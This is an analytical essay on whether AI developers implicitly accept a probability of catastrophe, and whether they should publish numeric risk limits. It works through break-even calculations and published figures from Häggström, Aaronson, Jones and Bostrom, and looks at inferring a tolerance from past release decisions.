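# Do AI developers already accept a probability of catastrophe? The implicit risk tolerance argument for numeric limits

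## The argument and the terms it uses

According to the implicit risk tolerance argument, a company that trains or releases one of the most capable AI models already accepts some probability of catastrophe, meaning mass death or human extinction. Proponents say that a company that declines to name the probability has still made that choice but hidden it. They usually add that developers or their regulators should put a ceiling in writing, so that everyone knows how large a chance of which disaster is too large.

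*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* (SaferAI, 2024) illustrates the argument with a dialogue. SaferAI rates how well AI companies manage risk. In the dialogue, two people argue about a standard at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic's policy defined "AI safety levels", one of which, ASL-3, stood for a certain degree of dangerous ability and the safeguards that went with it. Person A thinks ASL-3 is too dangerous because one particular chain of events could kill more than a million people and is quite likely even with the safeguards. Person B disagrees and puts the chance at about 5%. When A asks whether B finds 5% acceptable, B says yes, because the developer probably can't get the figure much lower and the risk of doing nothing is at least as high.

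SaferAI presents this exchange as a type of conversation its staff encountered "quite a lot", not as a transcript, so it illustrates a pattern but doesn't measure how common the pattern is. Up to the 5% figure, A and B are arguing about how likely the deaths are, and tests of the model or the judgement of biologists could change either one's mind. After A's question, they are arguing about what probability is too high. A 5% chance of a million deaths means 50,000 expected deaths, and two people can agree on that figure but still disagree about whether to go ahead.

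### Estimates and limits

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI-specific risk management standards predate such models and deal with narrower systems. They list consistent criteria for acceptable risk across developers as an open problem. Developers therefore have no settled industry figure to use.

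A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. For example, B has a credence of about 0.05 that the million deaths will happen under ASL-3 safeguards. A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely a specific harm is if someone takes a given action. It may be based on one person's credence, a survey of experts, or a model of how an accident would unfold.

A risk tolerance is the highest risk at which an actor would still go ahead. It becomes a numeric limit when somebody states it as the maximum permitted probability of a named harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such a limit a "risk threshold" and treats "risk tolerance" as another name for it.

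*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) holds up aviation as a model. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures, those that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, to less than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers must separately estimate how often each design will fail catastrophically. If they discover that a part fails more often than they thought, they raise the estimate without changing the limit.

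In established practice, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation also sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses likelihood and severity and compares the result with those criteria. Person B does the reverse, starting with the 5% estimate and then deciding that 5% is acceptable. The danger is that someone who chooses a limit after seeing the estimate is likely to set it just above that estimate.

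It matters whether people disagree about how large the risk is or about how much risk to accept. Suppose A estimates 20% and B 5%, and both would stop at 10%. Better evidence could end that dispute. Now suppose both estimate 5%, but A would stop at 1% and B at 10%. Learning more about the model will help only if it moves their shared estimate below 1% or above 10%. SaferAI claims that many disagreements about safeguards are of the second kind, and that people who try to settle them by testing models are "just burying them". The claim is plausible, though SaferAI doesn't count such disagreements.

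### How a capability threshold can contain a tolerance

AI companies have mostly written their policies in terms of what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's policy requires further safeguards. For instance, a policy might require a company to protect a model's files against better-equipped thieves once the model can give serious help with a cyberattack. Such a rule includes no probability, but *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* claims that companies that define a capability threshold are picking an implicit quantitative risk tolerance, "whether they realize it or not".

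The reasoning behind this is easiest to follow in the version that Campos and colleagues published a few months later. In their account, any two of a model's ability, the strength of the safeguards, and the risk tolerance determine the third. Let R(c, m) be the probability per year of some named harm from a model of ability c under safeguards m. A policy that allows a model of ability c* to go ahead under safeguards m* permits a risk of at least R(c*, m*), and more if the model's ability can keep growing before the next threshold applies.

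Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a developer must hold a model at "security level 3" if it solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. The requirement is meant to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. That harm is far short of a catastrophe, but a rule for catastrophic harm would have the same structure. If the clause about 1% were removed, the rule would still allow the same models under the same safeguards. The risk would be unchanged, but readers of the rule could no longer see the figure.

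This establishes something about the risk that a policy permits, but it is less clear that it establishes anything about the company's attitude to that risk. R depends on facts about the world, such as how many people want to do harm, how good they are at it, and how well the safeguards hold. A company permits R(c*, m*) even if it has never estimated R or has estimated it badly, but it would be odd to say that the company finds a figure acceptable when it doesn't know the figure. Campos and colleagues concede that quantitative links between capabilities and risks are still difficult to establish with current methods, so in many real cases nobody inside or outside the company knows the third quantity.

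### The steps

Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Going ahead with a frontier model carries a non-zero chance of catastrophe.
2. Whoever goes ahead accepts that chance.
3. There is some level of risk at which they would not go ahead.
4. That level exists whether or not anyone has written it down.
5. So a developer that says nothing about the level hides a choice and does not avoid one.
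6. So the developer should state the level as a number.

None of the works cited here sets out all six steps in this form. Koessler and colleagues, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, come closest to stating the first two. They write that companies that develop and deploy AI systems "necessarily accept some level of risk", and give the example of a 0.01% chance in a case about bioweapons. On their view, a company that cannot reduce the chance to zero and goes ahead anyway has accepted whatever chance remains, however small. They also assert something like steps 4 and 5 when they write that decisions about which risks are acceptable are "currently being made implicitly".

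SaferAI concentrates on steps 4 and 5. It argued in its 2024 post that capability thresholds without further grounding merely hide the difficulty of deciding how much risk is acceptable. Campos and colleagues make the same point about safeguards, writing that developers implicitly define their tolerance when they choose their mitigations, and that most outsiders cannot tell what it is. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write that each capability threshold "functions as an implicit risk tolerance" and that a company that has stated no tolerance "nonetheless will operate with one". All three works come from SaferAI, and the two papers share several authors, so their agreement is not independent support. But Stelling and colleagues also reviewed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and found that none expressed a tolerance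 as a combination of probability and severity, which is a fact that step 5 needs.

Hardly anyone argues for step 3, perhaps because it seems too obvious to defend. Almost nobody would release a product that they thought 90% likely to kill everyone. A's question to B assumes the step, since B's "yes" to 5% is informative only if B would have said "no" to some higher figure. But B's reasons cast some doubt on it, because they concern what the developer could achieve with more safeguards and what happens if it holds back, not the 5% figure itself. If either changed, B might refuse 5% or accept 8%. So if a level exists, it may depend on the options in a particular choice and not apply to the developer in general.

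Each step faces a different test, and several of them face more than one.

| Step | What tests it | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Going ahead carries some chance of catastrophe | Which action, which harm, and how likely the same harm would be if the developer held back | Specifying the decision and calculating the probability it can bear |
| 2. Whoever goes ahead accepts that chance | Whether people accept risks one by one or only the options that carry them; whether they need a single probability in mind in order to act | Specifying the decision and calculating the probability it can bear; Whether acting requires a single probability |
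| 3. At some level they would not go ahead | Where holding back becomes the better option, and what becomes of that point when a credence is imprecise and covers a range | Specifying the decision and calculating the probability it can bear; Choosing when the probability is a range |
| 4. The level exists even if unwritten | Whether an actor's conduct points to one level or fits many | Inferring a tolerance from past decisions |
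| 5. Silence hides a choice | What companies' policies and releases in fact give away | Reading company policies and release decisions for the limits they imply |
| 6. The developer should state a number | What a published number would do, and for whom | Deciding whether to publish a number, and in what form |

### What the authors want, and the missing premise

In 2024, SaferAI recommended that companies reverse the usual order of work. A company should first define a quantitative risk tolerance, expressed as the product of probability and severity. It should then use estimated risk scenarios to translate that tolerance into pairs of capability thresholds and safeguard targets. Campos and colleagues keep this plan but relax it for the short term. Where severity is hard to quantify, a developer may describe the harm in words and attach a probability to it, such as no more than a 10% chance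 per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They also think that regulators should set the tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, and that developers should set it only until regulators take over. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate body to set limits, and they think limits should inform a company's decisions but not determine them.

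All of this goes well beyond step 5. Even if a developer's silence hides a choice, it doesn't follow that the developer should reveal it, or that a number is the right way to do so. A surgeon presumably has some risk of death above which she would refuse to operate, but patients rarely ask what it is. They ask for her estimate of the risk, because they can decide for themselves how much risk to accept. An argument from a hidden choice to a published limit needs a premise about why outsiders should know the developer's limit, and why it should be stated as a number.

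One candidate starts from a difference between the two cases. The people who would die in an AI catastrophe have not signed a consent form, so they cannot apply their own tolerance by walking away. If they know the company's limit, though, they can object to it and check whether the company keeps to it. SaferAI makes a similar complaint about current practice, arguing that when a company does not justify its capability thresholds, critics have nothing to dispute. Stelling and colleagues add that a stated tolerance gives outsiders a reference point, so they notice when a company quietly weakens its standards.

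SaferAI also argues that estimating risk helps companies understand it, because to produce a number, a developer has to work out who would do the harm, by what steps, and which of the model's abilities they would need. It points to nuclear power, where the first probabilistic estimates were poor but, according to SaferAI, led experts to publish their methods and improve them in response to outside criticism. But this is a reason to make estimates, and it would hold even if nobody published a limit.

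These are claims about what would happen if developers stated numbers, and a person could accept steps 1 to 5 while rejecting all of them. The most likely reason to reject them is that risk estimates are too unreliable for a limit to be effective. Koessler and colleagues think risk limits are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably, so they would not let a limit settle the decision.

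The meaning of "the level" also changes during the argument. In steps 3 and 4 it is the level of risk at which the developer would in fact stop, but in step 6 it is a ceiling the developer commits to respect. The definitions in Campos and colleagues cover both meanings. Their glossary defines a tolerance as the level of risk that society or developers are willing to accept, and their main text defines it as a level that developers commit not to exceed. Suppose a developer would actually stop at a 5% chance of a million deaths. If it publishes 5%, it has been candid, but the public still has to decide whether 5% is tolerable. If it publishes 0.1%, that may be a much better promise, but the developer has not disclosed the level that step 4 is about.

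## Specifying the decision and calculating the probability it can bear

According to step 2 of the argument, anyone who goes ahead with a frontier model accepts the chance of catastrophe that comes with it. Whether that is true depends on what "accept" means, and here it could mean at least three things.

On the consent reading, a developer accepts a risk when it knows roughly how large the risk is and agrees to take it, as Person B does with 5%. On the conduct reading, a developer accepts a risk when its staff know some chance of catastrophe remains and go ahead as if that chance were acceptable, even if nobody has quantified it. On the exposure reading, a developer accepts whatever risk its policy carries, regardless of what anyone at the company believes.

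The first nuclear test, in July 1945, shows how much these readings can differ. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) recounts that physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and thought ignition very unlikely, but still called further work "highly desirable" in their report. The project went ahead with the test. Physicists now know that ignition was impossible, so on the exposure reading the people in charge accepted no risk. That seems wrong, because they didn't know this at the time. On the conduct reading, they accepted whatever doubt remained.

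The exposure reading is also wrong in the other direction, because it treats a risk someone couldn't have known about as one they were willing to take. A taxi driver whose brakes have a fault that no mechanic could have found exposes his passengers to a serious risk, but it would be odd to accuse him of hiding how much danger he is willing to put them in.

The argument therefore needs the conduct reading. If "accept" meant consent, step 2 would be false of any developer that has never estimated the risk, and the argument is meant to cover them too. If it meant exposure, step 2 would be true almost by definition, but step 5 wouldn't follow, because a company can't hide a choice it never knew it was making. On the conduct reading, step 1 must concern the chance of catastrophe as the developer understands it, so the argument wouldn't apply to a developer that sincerely put the chance at zero.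 Few developers could convincingly claim to believe that, since a company that has written a policy on bioweapons, or on losing control of its models, has at least considered that such things might happen.

On all three readings, the developer accepts the risk, not the people who would die. Häggström compares this to a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should try to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the developer, the driver asks the people he would put at risk. Häggström doesn't think that medical informed consent can simply be extended to AI, because giving every person a veto would block any project that affects many people. He calls instead for democratic consent, which he thinks is missing.

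### People accept options

Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Acceptable Risk* (1981). They argued that people accept options, not risks. An option combines benefits, drawbacks and dangers, and someone who chooses it hasn't endorsed each of them. For example, a patient might agree to an operation with a 5% risk of death because she will otherwise die within the year. Her consent doesn't show that she tolerates a 5% risk in general, since she would presumably refuse it for a cosmetic procedure, or even for the life-saving operation if another surgeon offered a 1% risk.

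If Fischhoff and colleagues are right, a risk tolerance is a property of a choice among alternatives, not of a person or company. A weaker form of Step 3 still holds. If the options, benefits and harm stay fixed and only the probability of catastrophe rises, most people will at some point switch to another option. But an outsider who knows the switching point for one decision learns little about the next, where the benefits or alternatives may differ.

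The objection doesn't rule out general limits. The aviation limit on catastrophic failures covers a class of aircraft, and it works reasonably well because the flights have similar benefits and potential losses. Anyone who proposes a single limit for frontier models has to show that the decisions it covers are similar enough, or set the limit low enough that the differences don't matter.

### What has to be fixed first

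Anyone who wants to calculate a break-even probability must first settle the act, the harm, the period, the alternative and the baseline risk.

The decision might be to train a model, use it inside the company, or release it. Thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, but customers can misuse it only once they have access. Training also carries some of the risk of a later release, because a company that has paid for a training run will probably want to sell the result.

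Koessler and colleagues point out that a company or regulator must decide which harm scenarios a limit covers before asking what level is acceptable. Even catastrophes vary enormously in severity. The death of all 8 billion people alive would mean 8,000 times as many deaths as the million in SaferAI's dialogue, not counting future generations.

The period matters because small annual risks add up. A risk of 1% a year comes to about 33% over 40 years, so a person who quotes 1% and a person who quotes 33% may be describing the same risk.

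The alternative might be never releasing the model, releasing it six months later with better safeguards, or giving it to a few vetted customers. The baseline risk is the probability of the same harm, over the same period, if the developer takes that alternative. A developer that says only "We accept a 1% risk" has not specified the harm, the period, or the alternative.

### Absolute and marginal risk

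The absolute risk, *p*, is the probability of catastrophe if the developer goes ahead. The marginal risk is *p* − *q*, where *q* is the baseline risk. If the chance of a deadly engineered pandemic over ten years is 1.0% without a model and 1.1% with it, the absolute risk is 1.1% and the marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes marginal risk as generally sensible to measure, and easier to measure than absolute risk. It lists several baselines in use: human performance on the same task, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The marginal risk of the same release can differ greatly depending on which baseline is used.

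Williams and colleagues are most worried about comparisons with a competitor's model. A company may reason that if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, weakening its own safeguards won't make the world much more dangerous. To conclude this, the company would need to know how capable and well protected the rival's model is, which is hard to establish from outside. The reasoning also holds only if the harm doesn't grow with the number of users and people can't do more damage with two models than with one.

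Even when all of those conditions hold, companies that each calculate their own marginal risk can miss the risk they create together. Suppose two companies have models that could each help someone build the same weapon. Releasing either model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of mass death, and releasing the other then adds nothing. Each company, taking its rival's release as given, correctly calculates a marginal risk of zero, although together they have created a risk of 1 in 1,000. A regulator with power over both should use a baseline in which neither model is released, and so should the companies if they could agree to hold back together.

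Disputes about baselines often begin with the claim that holding back is risky too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes the decision about whether to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a choice "between different risky trajectories". He argues that if nobody builds it, 170,000 people will keep dying every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and humanity will remain exposed to other threats to its existence.

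These two downsides of holding back enter the calculation in different places. Deaths from heart disease that a model would prevent count towards its benefit rather than *q*, because they are not a catastrophe in the sense of the argument. The chance of a nuclear war that ends civilisation is part of *q*, provided the harm under discussion is the end of civilisation from any cause.

### The break-even probability

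Let *B* be the benefit of going ahead if all goes well, and *L* the loss in a catastrophe, both in the same unit and both measured against holding back safely. Start with no baseline risk, so that holding back has a value of zero. Going ahead brings *B* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *L* with probability *p*, so its expected value is

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*.

This is greater than zero when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

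The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Below it, going ahead has the higher expected value, and above it, holding back does.

In an example with made-up figures, a developer is choosing between releasing a model and never releasing it. If all goes well, the model's benefits are worth as much as saving 800,000 lives. The catastrophe would kill all 8 billion living people within ten years. The break-even probability is 800,000 / 8,000,800,000, or about 1 in 10,000. At that probability the expected number of deaths is about 800,000, which cancels the benefit.

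Now add a baseline risk. Holding back has an expected value of −*qL*, and going ahead is better when

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* > −*qL*,

which rearranges to

*p* < (*B* + *qL*) / (*B* + *L*).

If *q* is 1 in 1,000, the break-even probability in the example rises elevenfold, to about 1.1 in 1,000. This seems to give developers a strong reason to point to the dangers of holding back.

It is much weaker than it looks, because *p* is now the total probability of extinction after release, from the model or any other cause. If the release doesn't reduce the other dangers, their probability stays at 1 in 1,000, and the model itself can add only about 1 in 10,000, as before. The model can add more risk than that only if its release reduces the other dangers. If the release halved them, to 1 in 2,000, the model's own risk could rise to about 6 in 10,000.

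Person B defends the 5% by telling A that the risk of doing nothing is at least as high, but B doesn't make clear whether the 5% is the total risk after release or only the risk the model adds. If 5% is the total chance of the million deaths after release, and the chance without release is at least 5%, any positive benefit is enough to justify release. If the model instead adds its own 5% to an independent 5% that remains, the total is close to 10%, and B would need a benefit worth more than 50,000 lives to justify release.

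Adding a third option can change the answer. In the earlier example without a baseline risk, if the developer estimates *p* at 1 in 20,000, well below break-even, releasing now has an expected value of about 400,000 lives, which beats never releasing. But if a delay would halve the risk and reduce the benefit by a tenth, the delayed release is worth about 720,000 − 200,000 = 520,000 lives. So a risk of 1 in 20,000 is worth taking if the only alternative is never releasing, but not if the developer can delay. This example illustrates the objection of Fischhoff and colleagues.

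Under the formula, an expected gain of even one life is also enough to justify going ahead. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, wants a wider margin because the calculation could easily contain large errors. He thinks benefits 1.1 times the costs are not enough to justify imposing a significant risk on others, but 10 times might be. If the expected benefit must be ten times the expected loss, the break-even probability becomes *B* / (*B* + 10*L*), and the limit in the example falls to about 1 in 100,000. Saunders also says he fears the costs of action more than those of inaction where failures are unrecoverable. Someone who agrees with him will give little weight to the argument that holding back is also risky.

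The formula gives step 3 the defence it lacked, for anyone who reasons by expected value. As long as *B* is finite and a catastrophe is a real loss, the break-even probability is below 1, so they would stop at some level of risk. But developers may not reason this way, and they may not agree on the values of *B* and *L*.

### Four published figures

Häggström considers a model with a 1 in 1 million chance of killing everyone. In a population of 8 billion, that is 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". To break even, the model would need a benefit worth at least 8,000 lives, and Häggström doesn't rule out such a benefit. He declines to give a figure for his own tolerance, but places it far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages.

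In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes his "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and says that it "might be as high as 0.02". Readers took this for his estimate of the risk from AI. He replied that he had never said so, and then gave a separate estimate, also around 2%, of the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. This second figure is unrelated to the risk he would accept. In *On being wrong about AI* he explains, with some irony, that he got it by taking the geometric mean of the 50% that his most worried friends might find sane and the 0.1% that his other friends might.

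Aaronson also put the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century well above 2% even before AI, and thinks the AI race is at least about as likely to save humanity as to end it. These claims concern *q* and how far AI would reduce it, and they could justify going ahead even for someone with no interest in the great questions. Aaronson's 2% is the risk of catastrophe he would accept in return for answers to those questions, whereas Häggström describes the Faust parameter as a limit on the extinction risk from continued AI development, which is a different decision.

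The economist Charles Jones (2023) derives his figures from a growth model in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He supposes that AI raises growth in consumption to 10% a year but brings a risk of extinction each year that people use it. He considers annual risks of 1% and 2%, which he describes as "completely made up". He values a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption, or $250,000 against $40,000. At a 1% annual risk, the expected loss from one more year of AI is worth 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% growth, so the extra year is worth having. At 2%, the loss is worth 12%, and society should shut the AI down at once.

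As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption, so at some point society should stop running the AI. When it should stop depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. Under logarithmic utility the value falls slowly, and society should run the AI for 40 years, multiplying consumption by 55 and accepting a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. Economists often assume a faster decline, with a coefficient of risk aversion of 2 or 3. With a coefficient of 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of about 4%. With a coefficient of 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of about 2%.

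Jones's second model has a single risk at the moment of adoption, which makes it easier to compare with the break-even formula. His cutoff is one minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it. He sets the value of death at zero, so *L* is all the welfare people would have had without AI, *B* is the welfare AI adds, and the cutoff equals *B* / (*B* + *L*). With 10% growth, the cutoff is 35% for nearly logarithmic utility, 4.9% for a risk aversion of 2, and 1.9% for a risk aversion of 3.

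Even infinite consumption raises the last two figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because at those levels of risk aversion consumption can improve a life only up to a limit. The cutoffs rise much more, to 29% and 26.5% under 10% growth, if AI also halves the death rate so that people live to 200 on average instead of 100. Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think it is much worse, and their cutoffs would be lower.

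Bostrom's simplest calculation uses life expectancy alone. He assumes people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. Launching at once increases life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any *p* below about 97%. Here *L* is 40 years and *B* is 1,360. If success brought only 20 extra years, the cutoff would be 33%.

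The tolerable risk falls steeply once safety research can reduce the risk over time, because Bostrom then compares launching now with launching later. The values he assigns to life and death stay the same. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for various starting risks and rates of progress, and the risk left at launch can be calculated from these. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, it is best to wait until the risk is down to about 19%, whether it started at 20% or 80%. If research cuts it by 50% a year, it is best to wait until the risk is about 3%, and at 90% a year, about 1%.

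Bostrom's calculations also count only people who are already alive. He explicitly adopts this "person-affecting" perspective, leaves future generations for later work, and notes that other factors would matter to an overall verdict. Discounting future years at 3% a year also changes the results considerably. Without safety progress, it is then best to launch at a 20% risk and never to launch at a 50% risk.

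### Why the figures are so far apart

When there is no baseline risk, the break-even probability depends only on the ratio of *B* to *L*, so a reader can convert each figure back into that ratio.

| Source and assumptions | Probability | Benefit relative to loss |
|---|---|---|
| Häggström, benefit needed to offset a 1 in 1 million risk | 0.0001% | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| Illustrative example, no baseline risk | 0.01% | 1 to 10,000 |
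| Jones, 10% growth, risk aversion of 3 | 1.9% | 1 to 52 |
| Aaronson, answers to the great questions | 2% | 1 to 49 |
| Jones, the same with the death rate halved | 26.5% | 1 to 2.8 |
| Bostrom, 20 extra years of life | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| Bostrom, 1,360 extra years of life | 97% | 34 to 1 |

Aaronson's ratio is only what his 2% would imply if he had reached it by expected value, and he doesn't say that he did.

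Much of the spread comes from counting different benefits. The illustrative example concerns one product, while Jones and Bostrom consider a technology that transforms the economy or abolishes ageing. A developer can't apply Bostrom's 97% to its next release unless that release would bring the 1,400-year lives. If the release only brings them a few months closer, *B* is the value of getting them those few months sooner.

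The choice of whom to count can matter just as much. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* has almost the same structure as Bostrom's timing model, but it aims for the survival of humanity rather than of each living person. It weighs the risk of deploying a superintelligent system against a constant background risk of extinction. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and research cuts the deployment risk by 10% a year, it is best to deploy when the deployment risk has fallen to about 1%. Bostrom's figure at the same rate of progress is about 19%, mainly because an average person's annual risk of death is about 25 times the assumed annual risk of human extinction.

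In the same model, a developer or government that cares mostly about its own survival faces a higher background risk than humanity does, so it will deploy sooner. With a background risk of 1% a year, the highest deployment risk it should accept rises from 1% to about 9%. A safety technique that cuts the risk from 20% to 5% could therefore lead such an actor to deploy when humanity would be better off waiting.

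Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the highest tolerable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. In Jones's model, if AI brings enormous growth but doesn't lengthen lives, this cutoff falls towards zero as the discount rate does, because the future that extinction would destroy counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, a lower discount rate can raise the cutoff above 90%, because future people would live longer too.

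### Expected value at tiny probabilities

All of these calculations multiply a probability by a value, and some decision theorists doubt that this is reasonable when the probability is tiny and the stakes are huge. The usual example is Pascal's Wager, in which a slim chance of an infinite reward outweighs every earthly consideration. Häggström thinks his figure of 8,000 expected deaths is close enough to such cases to be "on shaky grounds". He would give the figure very serious weight, but he isn't prepared to call the release wrong on that basis alone, or to say exactly how large a benefit would justify it.

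Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ future people could live on Earth. A 1 in 1 million risk to all of them means 10 billion expected deaths, more than the present population of the world. Under some of his less conservative estimates, which allow for settling other galaxies, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ means trillions of expected deaths. Häggström observes that crossing a street is probably more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, so anyone who took these calculations literally could hardly justify crossing one.

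One response is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. But people could then avoid the cutoff by dividing a risk into pieces. A developer with a 1 in 1 million risk could describe it as 1,000 separate decisions with a 1 in 1 billion risk each, and ignore them all. Another response is to put a ceiling on how much any outcome can matter, as Jones's higher levels of risk aversion do for consumption. Without such a ceiling, a large enough benefit could justify any gamble. But a similar ceiling on losses would mean that beyond some point further deaths hardly count, which many people will find hard to accept.

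Reasoning from a very small probability can be sound. Aviation regulators work with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour, and this isn't generally considered Pascalian because the loss is one aircraft and engineers have a great deal of evidence about how parts fail. The dispute about Pascalian reasoning also matters little if the risk is large. Someone who agrees with Häggström that present risks run to double-digit percentages can object to a release without settling that dispute.

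It matters most for a developer that believes its risk is tiny and wants to know whether it is tiny enough. As *L* grows and *B* stays the same, the break-even probability (*B* + *qL*) / (*B* + *L*) approaches *q*. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake and a benefit of 800,000 lives, the model must add less than 1 in 10 billion to the total risk. In practice, the rule is then that a release must not increase the probability of extinction at all. This rule is simple to state and doesn't require the developer to value the benefit precisely, but no existing test of a model could detect an increase that small.

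## Inferring a tolerance from past decisions

According to step 4, a developer would stop at some level of risk, even if nobody has written that level down. A risk tolerance inferred from an actor's conduct is called an implicit tolerance. An economist can similarly infer what a coffee is worth to a shopper from the prices at which she does and doesn't buy one. The economist knows those prices, but outsiders who watch a company release a model usually don't know how large the company thought the risk was.

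Let *e* be the developer's own estimate of the probability of a named catastrophe if it releases a model, and *t* the highest probability at which it would release it. If the developer goes ahead and acts on its tolerance, then

*e* ≤ *t*.

A release shows only that the developer's risk estimate, *e*, was no higher than its tolerance, *t*, and many pairs of values satisfy that inequality. Suppose two developers release similar models on the same day. One puts the chance of mass death at 1 in 1 million and would have accepted up to 1 in 100,000. The other puts it at 1 in 100 and would have accepted up to 1 in 20. The second developer's tolerance is 5,000 times the first's, but the two releases look the same from outside. An outsider learns just as little from a refusal, which shows only that *e* was above *t*. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 would have stopped the first developer, and an estimate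 of 1 in 10 would have stopped the second.

On the conduct reading of "accept", a company that goes ahead accepts the risk as its staff understand it. Critics are often tempted to substitute their own estimate. Someone who agrees with Häggström that the present risk runs to double-digit percentages may conclude that any company that goes ahead tolerates at least a 10% chance of extinction. But if the company's staff sincerely put the risk at 1 in 10,000, going ahead shows only that they tolerate that much. They may still be exposing everyone to a 10% risk, but then the grave charge against them is that they misjudged it.

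### What narrows the range

When a developer releases a model, its stated risk estimate is a lower bound on its tolerance. If it announces that the chance of mass death is 1 in 1,000 and then releases the model, its tolerance for that release is at least 1 in 1,000, but could be 1 in 10. Because going ahead after publishing a high estimate reveals a high tolerance, developers have a reason to publish a low estimate or none. Koessler and colleagues similarly worry that official limits may tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates.

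An upper bound on a developer's risk tolerance has to come from a decision not to release a model. Suppose the developer releases one model at an estimated risk of 1 in 1,000 and shelves another at 1 in 50. If it applied the same tolerance to both decisions, that tolerance lies between 0.1% and 2%. A later release at 1 in 200 would raise the lower bound to 0.5%.

This inference requires several conditions, one of which is that the two models offer similar benefits, because the break-even probability rises with the benefit. For example, a developer that reasons by expected value might have one model whose benefit is worth a twentieth of the loss in a catastrophe and a second whose benefit is worth only 1/99 of that loss. The break-even probability is 1 in 21, or nearly 5%, for the first model and 1% for the second. The developer would therefore release the first model at a 0.1% probability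 of catastrophe and shelve the second at 2%. An outsider who ignores the difference in benefits will conclude that the developer's tolerance is at most 2%, although it would have released the first model at 4%.

The available alternatives must also be similar. In the earlier example, the developer's best option was to delay a model with a 1 in 20,000 risk. An outsider who saw the delay would infer a tolerance below 1 in 20,000, although the developer would have accepted a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 if it had been unable to delay.

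Risk must also be the reason for the refusal. Companies shelve products because they cost too much to run, because of legal concerns, or because a better version is nearly ready, and a company that mentions safety in its announcement may have had these reasons too. The two estimates must concern the same harm over the same period, and the people who made the decisions must have had each estimate before deciding. The tolerance must also have stayed the same between the decisions, which is doubtful if the company has replaced half its board in that time.

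When an actor refuses a smaller risk and takes a larger one, no single tolerance fits both decisions. Either one of the conditions does not hold or the actor is inconsistent. Since the 1960s, researchers have looked for such patterns in how people and governments handle ordinary dangers.

### Starr and the risks people live with

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that society had found a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities by trial and error. If so, one could learn what people accept from accident statistics. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit measured in money for activities such as driving, flying, hunting and smoking. He concluded that acceptable risk grows with about the cube of the benefit, so people will accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He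 also concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them.

Starr didn't know how dangerous people thought these activities were, so he used the actual death rates, replacing *e* in the notation above with the true probability. This works only if people have a fair idea of the dangers, and Fischhoff and colleagues objected that they often don't. Someone who took up smoking in 1930 did not reveal a tolerance for lung cancer, because hardly anyone then knew of the link.

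Fischhoff and colleagues also objected that people often lack alternatives. A miner in a town with one employer may work in the mine every day even though he thinks it far too dangerous. His conduct shows that he prefers the risk to unemployment, but most people would not call that finding the risk acceptable. Even when people are well informed and free to choose, their past choices reflect the prices, laws and incomes of the time. An analyst who treats those choices as the standard for new technologies assumes that the old arrangements were good enough.

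For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, directly about the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought most of the current risks were too high, and the risks they perceived bore little relation to the benefits they perceived. This counts against the assumption that society has already found an acceptable balance. But when the participants said what level of risk would be acceptable, they did allow more risk for more benefit. Starr may therefore have been right that people want this trade-off, even if he was wrong that current risks already reflect it.

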